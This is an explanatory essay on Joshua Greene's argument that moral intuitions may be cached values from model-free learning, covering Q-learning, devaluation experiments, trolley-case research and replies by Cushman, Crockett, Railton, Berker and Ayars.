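# Joshua Greene on model-free learning and the limits of moral intuition

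## What is model-free learning, and how could it produce a moral intuition?

A moral intuition is a sense that an action is right or wrong, which comes to mind without any reasoning the person could identify. Most people have such intuitions about lying, incest or hitting a child, and philosophers rely heavily on them when testing a moral theory. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Joshua Greene asks how reliable these intuitions are and when people should accept or reject them. Greene has a doctorate in philosophy, works as a psychologist, and holds a chair in civil discourse at Harvard, according to Harvard University's *Joshua D. Greene picked for civil discourse professorship* (2026).

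The core of Greene's theory of where moral intuitions come from is an idea in computer science. Model-free learning is one of two ways an agent can learn from reward and punishment. It attaches a value directly to an action in a situation and keeps no record of what the action leads to. If human brains learn partly in this way, the feeling that an act is wrong could be a stored summary of how similar acts have turned out before.

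### The trolley cases

The theory grew out of a puzzle about two imaginary cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to another man, and can save the five only by pushing that man off so that his body stops the trolley. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet a large majority of people approve of diverting the trolley and only a small minority approve of the push. Greene notes that this pattern appears in many cultures and that very few people can give a coherent justification for it.

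Two traditions in ethics approach the two cases differently. Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right ultimately depends only on its consequences, so it favors killing one to save five in both cases. Deontology is the view that some actions are wrong in themselves, even when they would have the best consequences. Killing an innocent man with one's own hands is a plausible example of such an action.

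Greene's earlier explanation, developed with colleagues from 2001 onward, was a dual-process theory, which holds that two kinds of mental process produce moral judgments and can favor different ones. Controlled reasoning compares the number of lives at stake and favors saving the five in both cases. An automatic emotional reaction weighs against harming someone at close quarters, and only the footbridge case triggers it strongly. On this theory, the footbridge case feels like a dilemma because the two processes conflict, and the switch case feels easier because the emotional reaction is weak.

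Fiery Cushman, a psychologist then at Brown University, agreed in 2013 that there were two processes but thought that "emotion" and "reasoning" were the wrong names for them, because each involves both feeling and information processing. The process that favors the push has to register that five is more than one and also make saving five seem worth doing, which takes feeling. The process that opposes the push has to process information before it can react. Experiments show that people's judgments differ between a shove and the flip of a switch, and between a death that stops the trolley and one that is only a side effect, so the process has to detect both differences.

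Cushman proposed to distinguish the two processes by what they assign value to. One assigns value to actions, such as hitting. The other assigns value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and selects actions by their likely outcomes. Molly Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, independently reached much the same starting point. Greene once suggested that the reaction against pushing was an innate response specific to personal harm, but he credits Cushman's and Crockett's papers with persuading him that learning plays the dominant part.

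### Two ways to learn from reward

Model-based learning means learning a causal map of what actions lead to, and choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes. A rat that learns a maze this way knows which door opens onto which room and where the cheese is. It chooses a move by comparing possible routes on the map and taking the one that ends best, which is close to what people ordinarily call planning. This method is flexible, since a rat that learns a passage is blocked can work out a new route before moving. But it takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of rooms and doors. Each extra step in the calculation is also another chance to make a mistake.

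A model-free learner keeps one number for each action in each situation, with no map of where those actions lead. When it has to choose, it compares the numbers for the available actions. Reinforcement learning researchers call these numbers cached values. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, a 2013 paper on how animals might combine model-free and model-based strategies, describes them as aggregates that an animal can recall quickly. Greene calls them values attached directly to actions.

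The difficulty is getting the numbers right, above all for an early move whose payoff comes much later. One standard solution, known as Q-learning, applies this rule after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the learner's situation, called a state, and a is the action it takes there. Q(s,a) is the cached value of that action in that state, and the arrow means the expression on the right replaces the old value. The reward r immediately follows the action, and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest cached value among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the cached value.

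The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The reward received includes the cached value of the best next move, so arriving somewhere promising counts as a reward, and the move that led there gains value. Value passes from later moves to earlier ones in this way, and after enough runs a whole chain of moves can lead to a goal that the learner has no representation of.

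Greene illustrates this with a rat in a maze that has a blue room and a red room. Turning left in the blue room leads to the red room, and turning right in the red room leads to cheese. He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. The cheese is worth 10, every cached value starts at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 1. The run ends at the cheese, so there is no later value to count.

On the first run, the rat turns left in the blue room and enters the red room. It gets no reward, and no action in the red room has any value yet, so "left in the blue room" stays at 0. The rat then turns right and finds the cheese, and "right in the red room" rises from 0 to 5, half of the prediction error of 10. On the second run, turning left in the blue room leads to the red room, where the best action is now worth 5. The prediction error is 5, so "left in the blue room" rises to 2.5. The cheese then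 raises "right in the red room" from 5 to 7.5.

Now make the cheese worthless.

| Run | Worth of the cheese | "Left in the blue room" after the run | "Right in the red room" after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.375 | 1.875 |

On the third run the rat turns left and reaches a room whose best action still has a cached value of 7.5. That is 5 more than the 2.5 it expected, so the value of "left in the blue room" rises to 5. The rat then reaches the worthless cheese, and "right in the red room" drops to 3.75. After its first disappointment, the rat is therefore more inclined to turn left at the start than it was before the run. On the fourth run the red room's lower value starts to pull down the blue room's, and both values fall. They shrink toward zero but stay positive, so the old route keeps a small advantage unless walking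 carries a penalty or another route offers more. A model-based rat that knows the cheese is worthless stops at once, because its map shows that the left turn leads to the cheese.

Neuroscientists take the rule seriously as a description of real brains largely because of recordings from monkeys. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues gave monkeys juice after a visual cue and measured the activity of neurons that release dopamine. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice, as expected if they signal a prediction error, which should move from a reward to the earliest sign of it.

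### The devaluation test

In a devaluation test, experimenters make a reward worthless after training and check whether the trained action continues. In a common version, they train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in food, and put it straight back. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing for food it doesn't want. A model-free learner would do the same, because it assigns a high value to the lever press and doesn't link the press to food. Under other conditions, rats stop pressing, which suggests that they also have a model-based system.

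The amount of training seems to matter a great deal. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave out free pellets, and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea until those rats would no longer touch the pellets. A day later they returned the lever but disconnected it from the pellet dispenser, so that the rats could learn nothing new about what pressing would bring. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start. They had never felt sick after pressing a lever, so the usual explanation is that they combined two things they had learned, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea. Adams then compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Associating the pellets with nausea sharply reduced pressing in the rats with 100 presses but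 made little difference in those with 500, as if long practice had turned a plan into a habit.

Experimenters still use this design. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 paper, each mouse drank its fill before two separate tests, once of the flavored drink it had earned by pressing and once of a different flavor. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for than after the other flavor. A full stomach alone could not explain this difference, since the mice had drunk their fill before both tests.

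Habits have been much harder to demonstrate in people. One well-known experiment found that three days of training made volunteers keep pressing a key for a snack they had eaten to excess, while one day did not. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) recount in *The evaluation of devaluation* that three later teams failed to replicate this finding. They ran their own version with 107 students and replaced the snack with money, so that devaluation turned a gain into a loss. Extra training again made no difference, and most of the students adjusted their behavior. Those who kept pressing tended to be students for whom the devaluation had worked less well, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers conclude that these students were still pursuing something they wanted. They think people do have habits but that self-control usually hides them, and they cite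 experiments in which habits appeared when volunteers had to respond very fast.

Even a habit may not come from a cached value. On a rival theory, people use a model to choose a whole sequence of actions, then carry it out without checking the result. The resulting behavior can look much like model-free learning. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, designed two experiments to separate these possibilities and found evidence that people use both model-free learning and action sequences. Model-free learning in humans therefore has decent support, although a simple failure to adjust after devaluation is weak evidence of it.

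### Cushman's account of the footbridge

For a model-based process, both trolley cases are small decision trees in which one branch leads to five deaths and the other to one. The process will favor saving the five as long as the person cares most about lives and values them roughly equally. Cushman points out that the algorithm doesn't guarantee these priorities, and a model-based agent could just as well care most about its reputation or about staying within the law.

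A model-free process uses only the cached value of an action, not the outcomes stipulated in the story. Pushing people has usually ended badly: the victim cries, an adult scolds, or somebody pushes back. Flipping switches has no such history. On Cushman's account, the negative cached value of pushing therefore counts against saving more lives in the footbridge case, while little counts against saving more lives in the switch case.

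Hardly anyone has pushed a man off a bridge, but Cushman suggests that the relevant action may be "pushing a person", which small children do often until punishment and their victims' distress discourage them. People can also form cached values by watching what happens to others or from what others tell them. Each value belongs to an action in a particular situation, so swinging a hammer can have a positive value when the target is a nail and a negative one when it is a shin.

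On this account, pushing someone with the hands should seem worse than pushing him with the buttocks, even with equal contact and force, because the history of a typical kind of harm is what matters. Cushman left this prediction for future research.

Physical contact explains only part of the difference between the footbridge and switch cases. People also judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect, even when the physical action is the same. By one estimate, this distinction accounts for about half of the difference. Cushman's explanation is that model-free learning can attach values to steps in thought as well as to movements. Someone making coffee may choose the subgoal "get milk" because choosing it has led to good results before in that situation, without working out again what the milk is for. "Harm a person" can also be a subgoal, and it acquires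 a negative value because people who have adopted it have generally met with distress and reprimands. The footbridge plan has to include that subgoal, since the man's body stops the trolley, while the switch plan needs only "divert the trolley".

This is ingenious, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a value can attach to either a shove or an abstract subgoal, a defender could fit many patterns of judgment after the fact by choosing the right description. The account needs independent evidence of which descriptions the brain stores values for.

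Cushman gives a simpler explanation of why most people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, although the victim dies either way. He draws on research into the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Separate "go" and "no-go" processes there promote and inhibit behavior. When punishment follows an action, the system mostly stores a negative value for acting and hardly any positive value for holding back. Because doing nothing is always an option, it carries little stored value of its own. A person therefore has to think about the consequences of a deadly omission to condemn it fully.

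Cushman does not claim that learning explains every aversion to an action. Disgust at sex between siblings seems to depend at least partly on an evolved mechanism that responds to having grown up together. People also follow explicit rules about actions, such as not eating pork, and often apply them through deliberate thought.

### Crockett's third system

Crockett accepts that consequentialism resembles model-based choice and deontology resembles model-free choice, but she considers the resemblance superficial. She thinks deontological judgments probably come from several interacting systems, including one that Cushman leaves out of his explanation of the trolley cases.

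She calls this the Pavlovian system. It produces fixed reflexes to approach likely rewards and to withdraw or freeze when threatened with harm. An animal can learn which things are threatening, but its response does not change with the results. Holding still when something terrible may be about to happen is generally good policy. In a moral dilemma, the same reflex would discourage any active intervention, and more strongly when the action brings screams and gore to mind.

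Crockett compares the footbridge case with a variant in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the man, so that he falls onto the track and stops the trolley. The outcomes are identical, yet people accept the trapdoor more readily than the push. She treats the three systems as experts that each "vote" for an action. Mathematically, the values that the systems give to each action are summed, and a softmax function converts the totals into probabilities, so the action with the higher total is more likely but not certain. The model-based vote is the same in both variants. Pushing has a worse reinforcement history than flipping a switch and a more gruesome immediate result, so the other two systems give it a lower value.

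Her explanation of means and side effects is also quite different from Cushman's. It relies on pruning, the habit of abandoning a line of thought when it reaches something bad. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave volunteers a task that required planning several moves ahead and found that they stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as they met a large loss. They did this even when good results often lay beyond the loss, which made stopping overwhelmingly counterproductive.

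Suppose that saving five lives counts for +5 and killing one person for −1, and that pruning halves the value of everything on a branch that contains a death. Without pruning, flipping the switch is worth 4 whether it diverts the trolley or opens the trapdoor. If the switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, the death is on its own branch, so pruning halves only the death's value and the total is 4.5. If the switch opens the trapdoor, the rescue depends on the death and is on the same branch, so pruning halves both values and the total falls to 2. Killing as a means therefore looks worse, even though the person has learned nothing specific about using people as means.

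An experiment could test the two explanations against each other. If Cushman is right, the distinction should depend on a person's history with the subgoal of harming someone. Crockett's version predicts a similar distinction for any sufficiently bad outcome that comes between an action and its benefit, including non-moral outcomes. Huys and colleagues found that people prune in this way, though their task was not a moral one.

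Crockett adds that imagined experience could change moral intuitions. In a class of algorithms called Dyna, the model-based system generates imaginary experiences, and the model-free system updates its cached values from them as if they had really happened. A rat using Dyna with an accurate map could learn that the cheese had become worthless, imagine running through the maze a few times, and lower the values of both turns without leaving its nest. In people, the same process could attach a negative value to violent acts they have never committed. It could also revise an old value after the world has changed, provided their model of the world includes the change. The Pavlovian reflexes would not change. Crockett does not estimate how much imagined experience it would take to shift a value built up over years of real experience.

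## What does Greene conclude about when to trust moral intuitions?

Greene's 2017 paper is a reply to Peter Railton's defense of intuition in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, objected to the view, which Greene had helped develop, that moral intuitions are fast, automatic emotional reactions. He holds that these emotions belong to a flexible learning system, so a feeling about what to do can sum up a great deal of experience.

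His main example is a fictional defense attorney in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that she is losing the jury, and she feels more and more strongly that she should drop the detached, meticulous style she is known for. She speaks to the jurors from the heart and wins. Her choice went against her habits, so it was not a reflex, and she could not have worked it out from the observable facts alone. She acted on something she had learned from long experience but could not yet explain.

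Railton takes a similar view of a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, have sex once. They use several forms of birth control and come to no harm. People who hear the story still condemn the siblings after running out of reasons. Railton replies that the siblings gambled recklessly with their relationship, so people may be right to object even if they can't say why.

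Greene accepts almost all of this and calls the disagreement one of emphasis. He answers that an intuition can be flexible while it forms but inflexible when someone uses it. The learning may draw on years of varied experience, but at the moment of decision the feeling comes automatically. People can overrule their horror at pushing a man off a bridge, for example, but they can't stop feeling it.

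For the same reason, his conclusion changes little now that he traces the horror mainly to learning. He thinks a general-purpose habit system is just as myopic as the innate "myopic module" he once proposed. He points out that inborn reactions also come from a kind of trial and error, since an animal born afraid of its predators benefits from its ancestors' experience.

### Good data and a good trainer

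According to Greene, a learner needs good data and a good trainer to acquire a good intuition. Good data are cases that are representative enough of those the learner will later judge. A good trainer, which need not be a person, gives feedback that matches our values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba. A fishing instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching, and that depends on whether the aim is a good meal, a good price or a good fight.

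A rat that has learned a maze has bad data if someone then moves the cheese. Bad training can happen even if nothing in the rat's world changes. Greene imagines a rat whose favorite food contains a poison it can't detect, which builds up slowly until it kills the rat. Because every meal is rewarding, the rat's brain trains it to keep eating the food.

He concedes that a causal map would not save this rat, because a model-based rat that values the food would also plan a way to get it and die. But he thinks the model-based rat is closer to a solution, because if it understood English, someone could tell it about the poison and it could add the poison to its map. A model-free rat has no map to update and would need several bouts of nausea to learn to avoid the food. The warning works only because the model-based rat already regards death as worse than missing a meal, so a better map would not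 help a rat that cared only about taste.

Long deliberation doesn't guarantee a sound moral judgment either, a problem Greene describes with the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". A person who carefully weighs good and bad intuitions together may end up with a compromise between them, unless they know something about which ones are likely to be wrong.

### Bad training and public controversies

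Greene divides moral problems into two groups. "Me vs. Us" problems set one person's interests against those of their own group, and people deal with them using familiar rules against hitting, stealing and lying. People get plenty of practice at these problems, and most of the feedback comes from others who have to live with the results. He thinks intuitions work fairly well for them. "Us vs. Them" problems arise between groups with different interests and values. He counts disputes over abortion, capital punishment and national health insurance among these, because people's views on them depend heavily on which group they belong to.

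In these disputes, people learn from their group, which rewards them for agreeing with it. Greene cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggesting that people's views on climate change are better explained as solutions to a local social problem than as attempts to learn about the climate. Where most people doubt that the climate is changing, a learner who is sensitive to feedback will find that believing in climate change isn't rewarded. A more sophisticated learner would not avoid this lesson and might learn it faster.

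Greene then rewrites Railton's courtroom story. The attorney's client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and this time she faces a prosecutor whose intuitions are better than hers. The prosecutor stirs the jury's prejudices without naming them, and the jury convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers have learned how to persuade people, and this skill works equally well for just and unjust verdicts.

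Greene also argues that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. This is true if we count the opposing intuitions, but not if we count the people who hold them. If 90 people think slavery is wrong and 10 think it is fine, one of the two intuitions is mistaken, but 90 of the 100 people may have the right one. Disagreement gives each side a reason to check how its intuitions were trained, but it can't show how common bad intuitions are.

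Experience sometimes corrects a group's bias. Railton suggests that many Americans changed their feelings about same-sex marriage because relatives, friends and co-workers had come out to them. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay children are routinely born into families hostile to gay people. A racially prejudiced white couple, by contrast, will not unexpectedly have a Black child.

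### Bad data and the three rats

Philosophers commonly test a moral principle by applying it to particular cases, then adjust the principle and their judgments until the two fit. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. Consequentialism does badly on such tests because it recommends pushing the man in the footbridge case. Rawls also imagined a society in which enslaving a minority maximizes happiness, and Robert Nozick imagined a monster that gets more happiness from eating a person than the person would get from living a whole life.

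Greene objects that our intuitions have the worst data for these cases. Violence against innocent people nearly always has bad consequences, and people have learned to recoil from it. The footbridge case stipulates that an act of violence has the best possible consequences, but people still judge it by the same recoil. On slavery, he asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery maximizes happiness is nothing like ours, and feelings about real slavery are a poor guide to it.

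Greene thinks consequentialism is especially vulnerable to such cases because it is precise. For any act that feels terrible, a critic can invent a world in which that act does the most good. A Kantian faced with a counterexample can look for a subtler reading of the principle, and an Aristotelian has no principle definite enough for a counterexample to contradict.

The paper's title comes from a story about the devaluation test, in which a rat that has lost its appetite keeps pressing a lever for food. Greene imagines asking three such rats about the lever. The first, modeled on Kant, says he presses out of duty and tries to derive a "rat-a-gorical imperative" from pure reason. The phrase plays on Kant's categorical imperative, a moral law that binds people whatever they want. The second, modeled on Aristotle, thinks only a rat of poor character could feel no urge to press such a lever.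 The third, modeled on John Stuart Mill, notices that the pressing does nobody any good. She still feels strongly that she ought to press, and she knows such feelings are usually worth heeding, but she concludes that the experimenters have put her in an unusual situation, and she stops.

The story shows how a thoughtful creature could mistake a habit for a duty. But it makes the mistake look easier to spot than it is, because everyone can see that the lever is pointless. In the footbridge case a man dies, and consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether the reluctance to kill him is pointless.

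### The step to consequentialism

Greene's remedy is a "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. Philosophers would still adjust principles and judgments to fit each other, but would also consider what science has found about the processes that produce both. He expects consequentialism to do better under this method.

Greene starts from the claim that the main job of moral philosophy is to resolve moral disagreements. He doesn't defend this claim, and he acknowledges that Aristotle and Kant had other aims. He argues that hard moral disagreements need model-based thinking, because they are where habits are most likely to have been formed from bad data or bad training. Consequentialism, like model-based thinking, judges actions by their outcomes, so he describes it as model-based thinking applied to first principles, but he thinks deontology and virtue ethics can favor model-free thinking at that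 level.

One objection is that "it is better to save more lives" is an intuition too. Greene agrees that every moral view rests on some brute judgment of value, but he denies that all such judgments are alike. He follows the 19th-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in separating intuitions about particular acts and types of act from more abstract "philosophical" intuitions. The judgment that happiness is good is one of the abstract ones. It attaches to a goal and applies in many situations, unlike a cached value.

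This shows that the two judgments differ in kind, but not that the abstract one is right. The poisoned rat valued the wrong outcome, and having a map did not correct this. As Cushman pointed out, a model-based agent could care most about its own reputation. Even if Greene is right about how people should think through hard cases, he needs a separate argument that everyone's happiness counts equally. He refers readers to his 2013 book *Moral Tribes* for a fuller defense.

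Greene's practical advice is milder than his theory. He compares intuition to a camera's automatic settings and deliberation to its manual mode, which is flexible but slow and easy to get wrong. Working out costs and benefits every time could have very bad consequences, so a consequentialist should rely on good moral habits most of the time. Greene reserves deliberation for controversies between groups and for strange cases, and he still judges the habits by their consequences.

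### Could intuitions come from models?

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, questions the link between intuition and habit, drawing on recordings of rats' brains. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes on an internal map, especially in the parts it has visited less, and sometimes constructs shortcuts it has never taken. When the rat approaches a choice point, activity in the map spreads ahead along the alternative paths. Railton thinks that people, starting in infancy, build similar models of other people, including how much benefit or harm to expect from them. Spontaneous moral judgments could draw on these models and depart from their community's norms.

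In a long footnote, Greene accepts that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, like those people use to understand sentences or anticipate how objects will move. But he thinks these intuitions would be inflexible too. If English grammar suddenly changed, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, whereas a driver who learns that an event has moved can easily change route.

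The reply preserves his conclusion but makes it depend less on the learning theory. If the problem is that people can't adjust an intuition on demand, it matters less whether the intuition comes from a cached value or an unconscious model. Greene says he is sympathetic to this point, but he keeps the distinction because some moral judgments seem to have the precise signatures of model-free learning, which would allow a more exact diagnosis of where they fail. Unlike a cached value, an unconscious model could also predict the results of an act in a situation the person has never met, so intuition would not automatically fail in unusual cases.

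Greene has since dropped part of the contrast between "fast" and "slow" thinking that he fell back on in that footnote. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that dilemmas like the footbridge case do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still distinguishes a more emotional process from a more rational one, and bases this mainly on studies of patients with brain damage. The 2017 argument can still hold, since an intuition can be hard to revise whether it forms quickly or slowly.

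Railton also has a counterexample to the idea that pushing always feels wrong. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus. A passenger can save everyone on board by pushing an innocent person into him, so that both fall clear and die in the explosion as the bus pulls away. In Railton's informal surveys, most people approved of the push. Greene suggests that it may still cause a negative feeling, but one that the context makes easy to override. He allows that our reactions may respond to features nobody has identified yet, but insists that these reactions would still depend on past reinforcement, and therefore on the quality of the data.

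*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, reaches a conclusion close to Greene's on the narrower question of what sophisticated learning proves. It argues that philosophers can't appeal to their moral intuitions merely because a rational learning system produced them. They also have to give reasons to think those intuitions are trustworthy.

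### Does the science do any work?

The philosopher Selim Berker (2009) raised an older objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, which examined earlier arguments by Greene and Peter Singer for distrusting deontological intuitions. In the best version he could find, these intuitions respond to how "up close and personal" a harm is, this feature is morally irrelevant, and the intuitions therefore deserve no weight. Berker replied that the claim of irrelevance is itself a moral intuition, which brain scans don't support. He argued that once we accept this claim, the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument.

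Greene first answered in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he described as a work in progress. He agrees that science alone can't establish a moral conclusion, but argues that it can help support one. Suppose research shows that the defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. We need the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant to conclude that those decisions are unfair, but that premise alone wouldn't show that any jury had been unfair.

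He makes the same kind of argument about the footbridge case, using an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2009. Each group of participants judged whether one of four ways of sacrificing the man was acceptable.

| How the man ends up on the track | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| A push with the hands | 31% |
| A push with a pole | 33% |
| A trapdoor, with the switch beside him | 59% |
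| A trapdoor, with the switch far away | 63% |

Touching the man made no significant difference, and neither did distance. The agent's use of muscular force on him did make a difference, but Greene thinks almost nobody, deontologist or not, would defend that factor as morally important. The researchers also asked whether people doubted that the plan would work in real life. Allowing for those doubts shrank the gap between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 percent.

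This answers the objection that the science adds nothing to the argument, because no one could have learned these percentages by reflection alone. But about four in ten people still did not accept using the trapdoor, where nobody pushes anyone. Their judgment may rest on the idea that it is wrong to use a person as a means, which many deontologists consider highly relevant. Greene regards that idea as another by-product of how the brain represents actions, but the four percentages don't establish this.

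Berker also argued that a deontologist could turn the argument around and say that consequentialist judgments miss something relevant, such as the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. Greene replies that consequentialists consciously count the lives at stake and ignore everything else, so muscular force can't be distorting their judgment. That is a good defense against the charge of responding to irrelevant features, but the deontologist objects to their ignoring everything else.

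In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) maintains that moral psychology favors certain forms of consequentialism. He advises people to trust deliberate reasoning over automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, and he treats disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticizes the notion of unfamiliarity. The notion is awkward to apply to the footbridge case, where most people agree that the push is wrong. The 2017 paper avoids part of this difficulty by also counting conflicts within a single person as disagreements.

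The 2017 argument also depends less on calling any feature of the case irrelevant, because Greene objects to how people acquired the intuition. But it still faces another of Berker's objections, that nobody can call a moral reaction a faulty shortcut without already knowing the right answers. Berker was responding to the argument that emotional reactions are unreliable shortcuts, and Greene's version also requires an account of what the reaction is a shortcut to.

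### Approximations of what?

Greene concludes that moral feelings are by nature "approximations of something else", and that this something else is sometimes not worth approximating. In the footbridge case, he thinks the feeling approximates the avoidance of bad consequences. If he is right, the feeling misfires when violence has the best consequences.

A deontologist does not have to accept this. What someone learns through reward need not be about the reward. Children learn that seven times eight is 56 partly because teachers praise them for saying so, but that does not make the answer an approximation of how to earn praise. Adults may scold a child for trying to hit someone and missing. A child trained that way could be learning a rule about hitting, which the adults hold for their own reasons.

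Greene's treatment of incest shows how much depends on this choice, since the aversion to it looks obsolete as a warning about disease but sensible as a warning about harm to family relationships. In the 2010 notes he discusses a real couple, half-siblings who met as adults, and supposes that they have made themselves unable to have children. He asks why the aversion should carry any moral weight in their case if it exists to prevent genetic disease. In 2017 he grants that the same aversion has good data behind it for Mark and Julie, insofar as they really are risking their relationship.

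The comparison with arithmetic also raises a problem for the deontologist, because anyone can check a multiplication without relying on how the answer feels. Someone whose whole case against consequentialism is that the push feels terrible has no such check, and Greene's argument gives them good reason for doubt. A deontologist who appeals to the separateness of persons is in a better position. That principle is not tied to any particular action, such as pushing, and it rests on the kind of abstract judgment about value that Greene relies on when he says that happiness is good.

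## Does the evidence show that moral intuitions are cached values?

Greene's diagnosis depends on three psychological claims. The first is that people dislike some actions even when they expect no harm from them. The second is that this dislike affects what they call wrong. The third is that the dislike comes from past reward and punishment, through a kind of learning that keeps no record of outcomes. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but it is weaker for the second and weakest for the third.

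### Pretend violence

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues divided 108 people into three groups. One group performed five fake acts of violence, including hitting a man's padded shin with a hammer, firing a replica gun in his face and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things. The rest did harmless tasks that took similar effort, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. The experimenter stressed that the violence was pretend and would hurt nobody.

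The researchers measured how strongly participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance tends to rise under threat. It rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in people about to do a harmless task. If the participants had only been picturing an injured victim, watching should have been as stressful as performing. The experiment resembles a devaluation test, because the reaction persisted without the action's usual result. But the researchers could not control how participants had acquired the reaction.

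The effect also appeared only in bodily reactions. People who performed the violence and people who watched it reported feeling about equally bad, and the three groups later gave similar answers to dilemmas about harming one person to save many. People with stronger bodily reactions were less willing to endorse such harm, with a correlation of −0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the researchers had found almost the same correlation, −0.31, in an earlier study where the stress came from counting backward in sevens, so some of the link may reflect a general sensitivity to stress. They also lost the physiological data of 33 people to equipment failures and other problems.

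### From aversion to condemnation

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, looked for a more direct link to moral judgment. They asked people how upsetting it would be to do harmless things that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. They also asked how upsetting it would be to see someone suffer, for instance by stepping on broken glass. They compared these answers with judgments about harming one person to save several. Their last experiment compared 23 ways of killing a terminally ill man who wants to die.

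| Experiment | Correlation of wrongness with aversion to the action | Correlation of wrongness with aversion to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 330 people who answered everything in one sitting | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two to three years earlier | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 146 people, each asked about either actions or outcomes | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 23 methods of mercy killing | 0.66 | 0.68 |

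Aversion to the action clearly did better in the second and third rows, but the two were level in the others. The researchers suggest this is because, in a dilemma where people die whatever happens, someone who hates suffering has a motive both to sacrifice the one and to spare him, and these motives may cancel out. In a mercy killing, by contrast, only one man dies. For that experiment, separate groups rated how wrong each method was, how much suffering it would cause, and how upsetting it would be to act it out in a film. The last two ratings together accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in wrongness, in roughly equal parts. A later reply, *Not just bad actions*, also argues that concern about outcomes contributes to condemnation.

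These results support Greene's claim that people partly judge an act by how it would feel to do it. They also suggest that some of the horror people feel at the footbridge case is concern for the man who dies, and that part is a response to the outcome.

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, the psychologist Alisabeth Ayars (2016) doubts that aversion is enough to produce condemnation. She imagines Sam, who goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam expected a pleasant coffee, so the prediction error is huge, and he may come to dread cafés. But he won't think that other people do wrong by visiting them. The volunteers who fired a fake gun presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either, however tense they felt.

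Ayars also points out that the correlations could have another cause. A person strongly committed to the rule "do not kill" might condemn the push and also dislike handling a stage knife because doing so resembles killing.

She suggests a hybrid, in which people condemn an act when it breaks a rule they accept and a learned aversion supports the rule. This fits a finding by Greene's group that physical force makes a sacrifice seem worse only when the harm is intentional. In the trapdoor experiment, a learned dislike of pushing could explain why approval rises when a trapdoor replaces the push, and the rule could explain why some people still object.

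The hybrid gives up much of the theory's appeal, which was that it explained these judgments without assuming that people store moral rules. It also makes Greene's argument harder to defend, because if a rule is part of the intuition, he can't discredit the whole intuition by showing that the feeling is a crude habit. He would also need to show that people learned the rule from bad data or bad training.

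### Does a person's history matter?

If past punishment produces the intuition, people with different pasts should judge differently. Ayars sees little sign of this. By one estimate about 90 percent of people condemn the push, and children do so by the age of three. Boys fight more than girls and watch more violent television, so she expects men to have a worse history with physical force and, if intuitions come from punishment, to condemn the push more. But in Banerjee, Huebner and Hauser's study of 8,778 online volunteers, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in such cases. Culture, religion and education also made little or no difference, although exposure to violence varies with social background.

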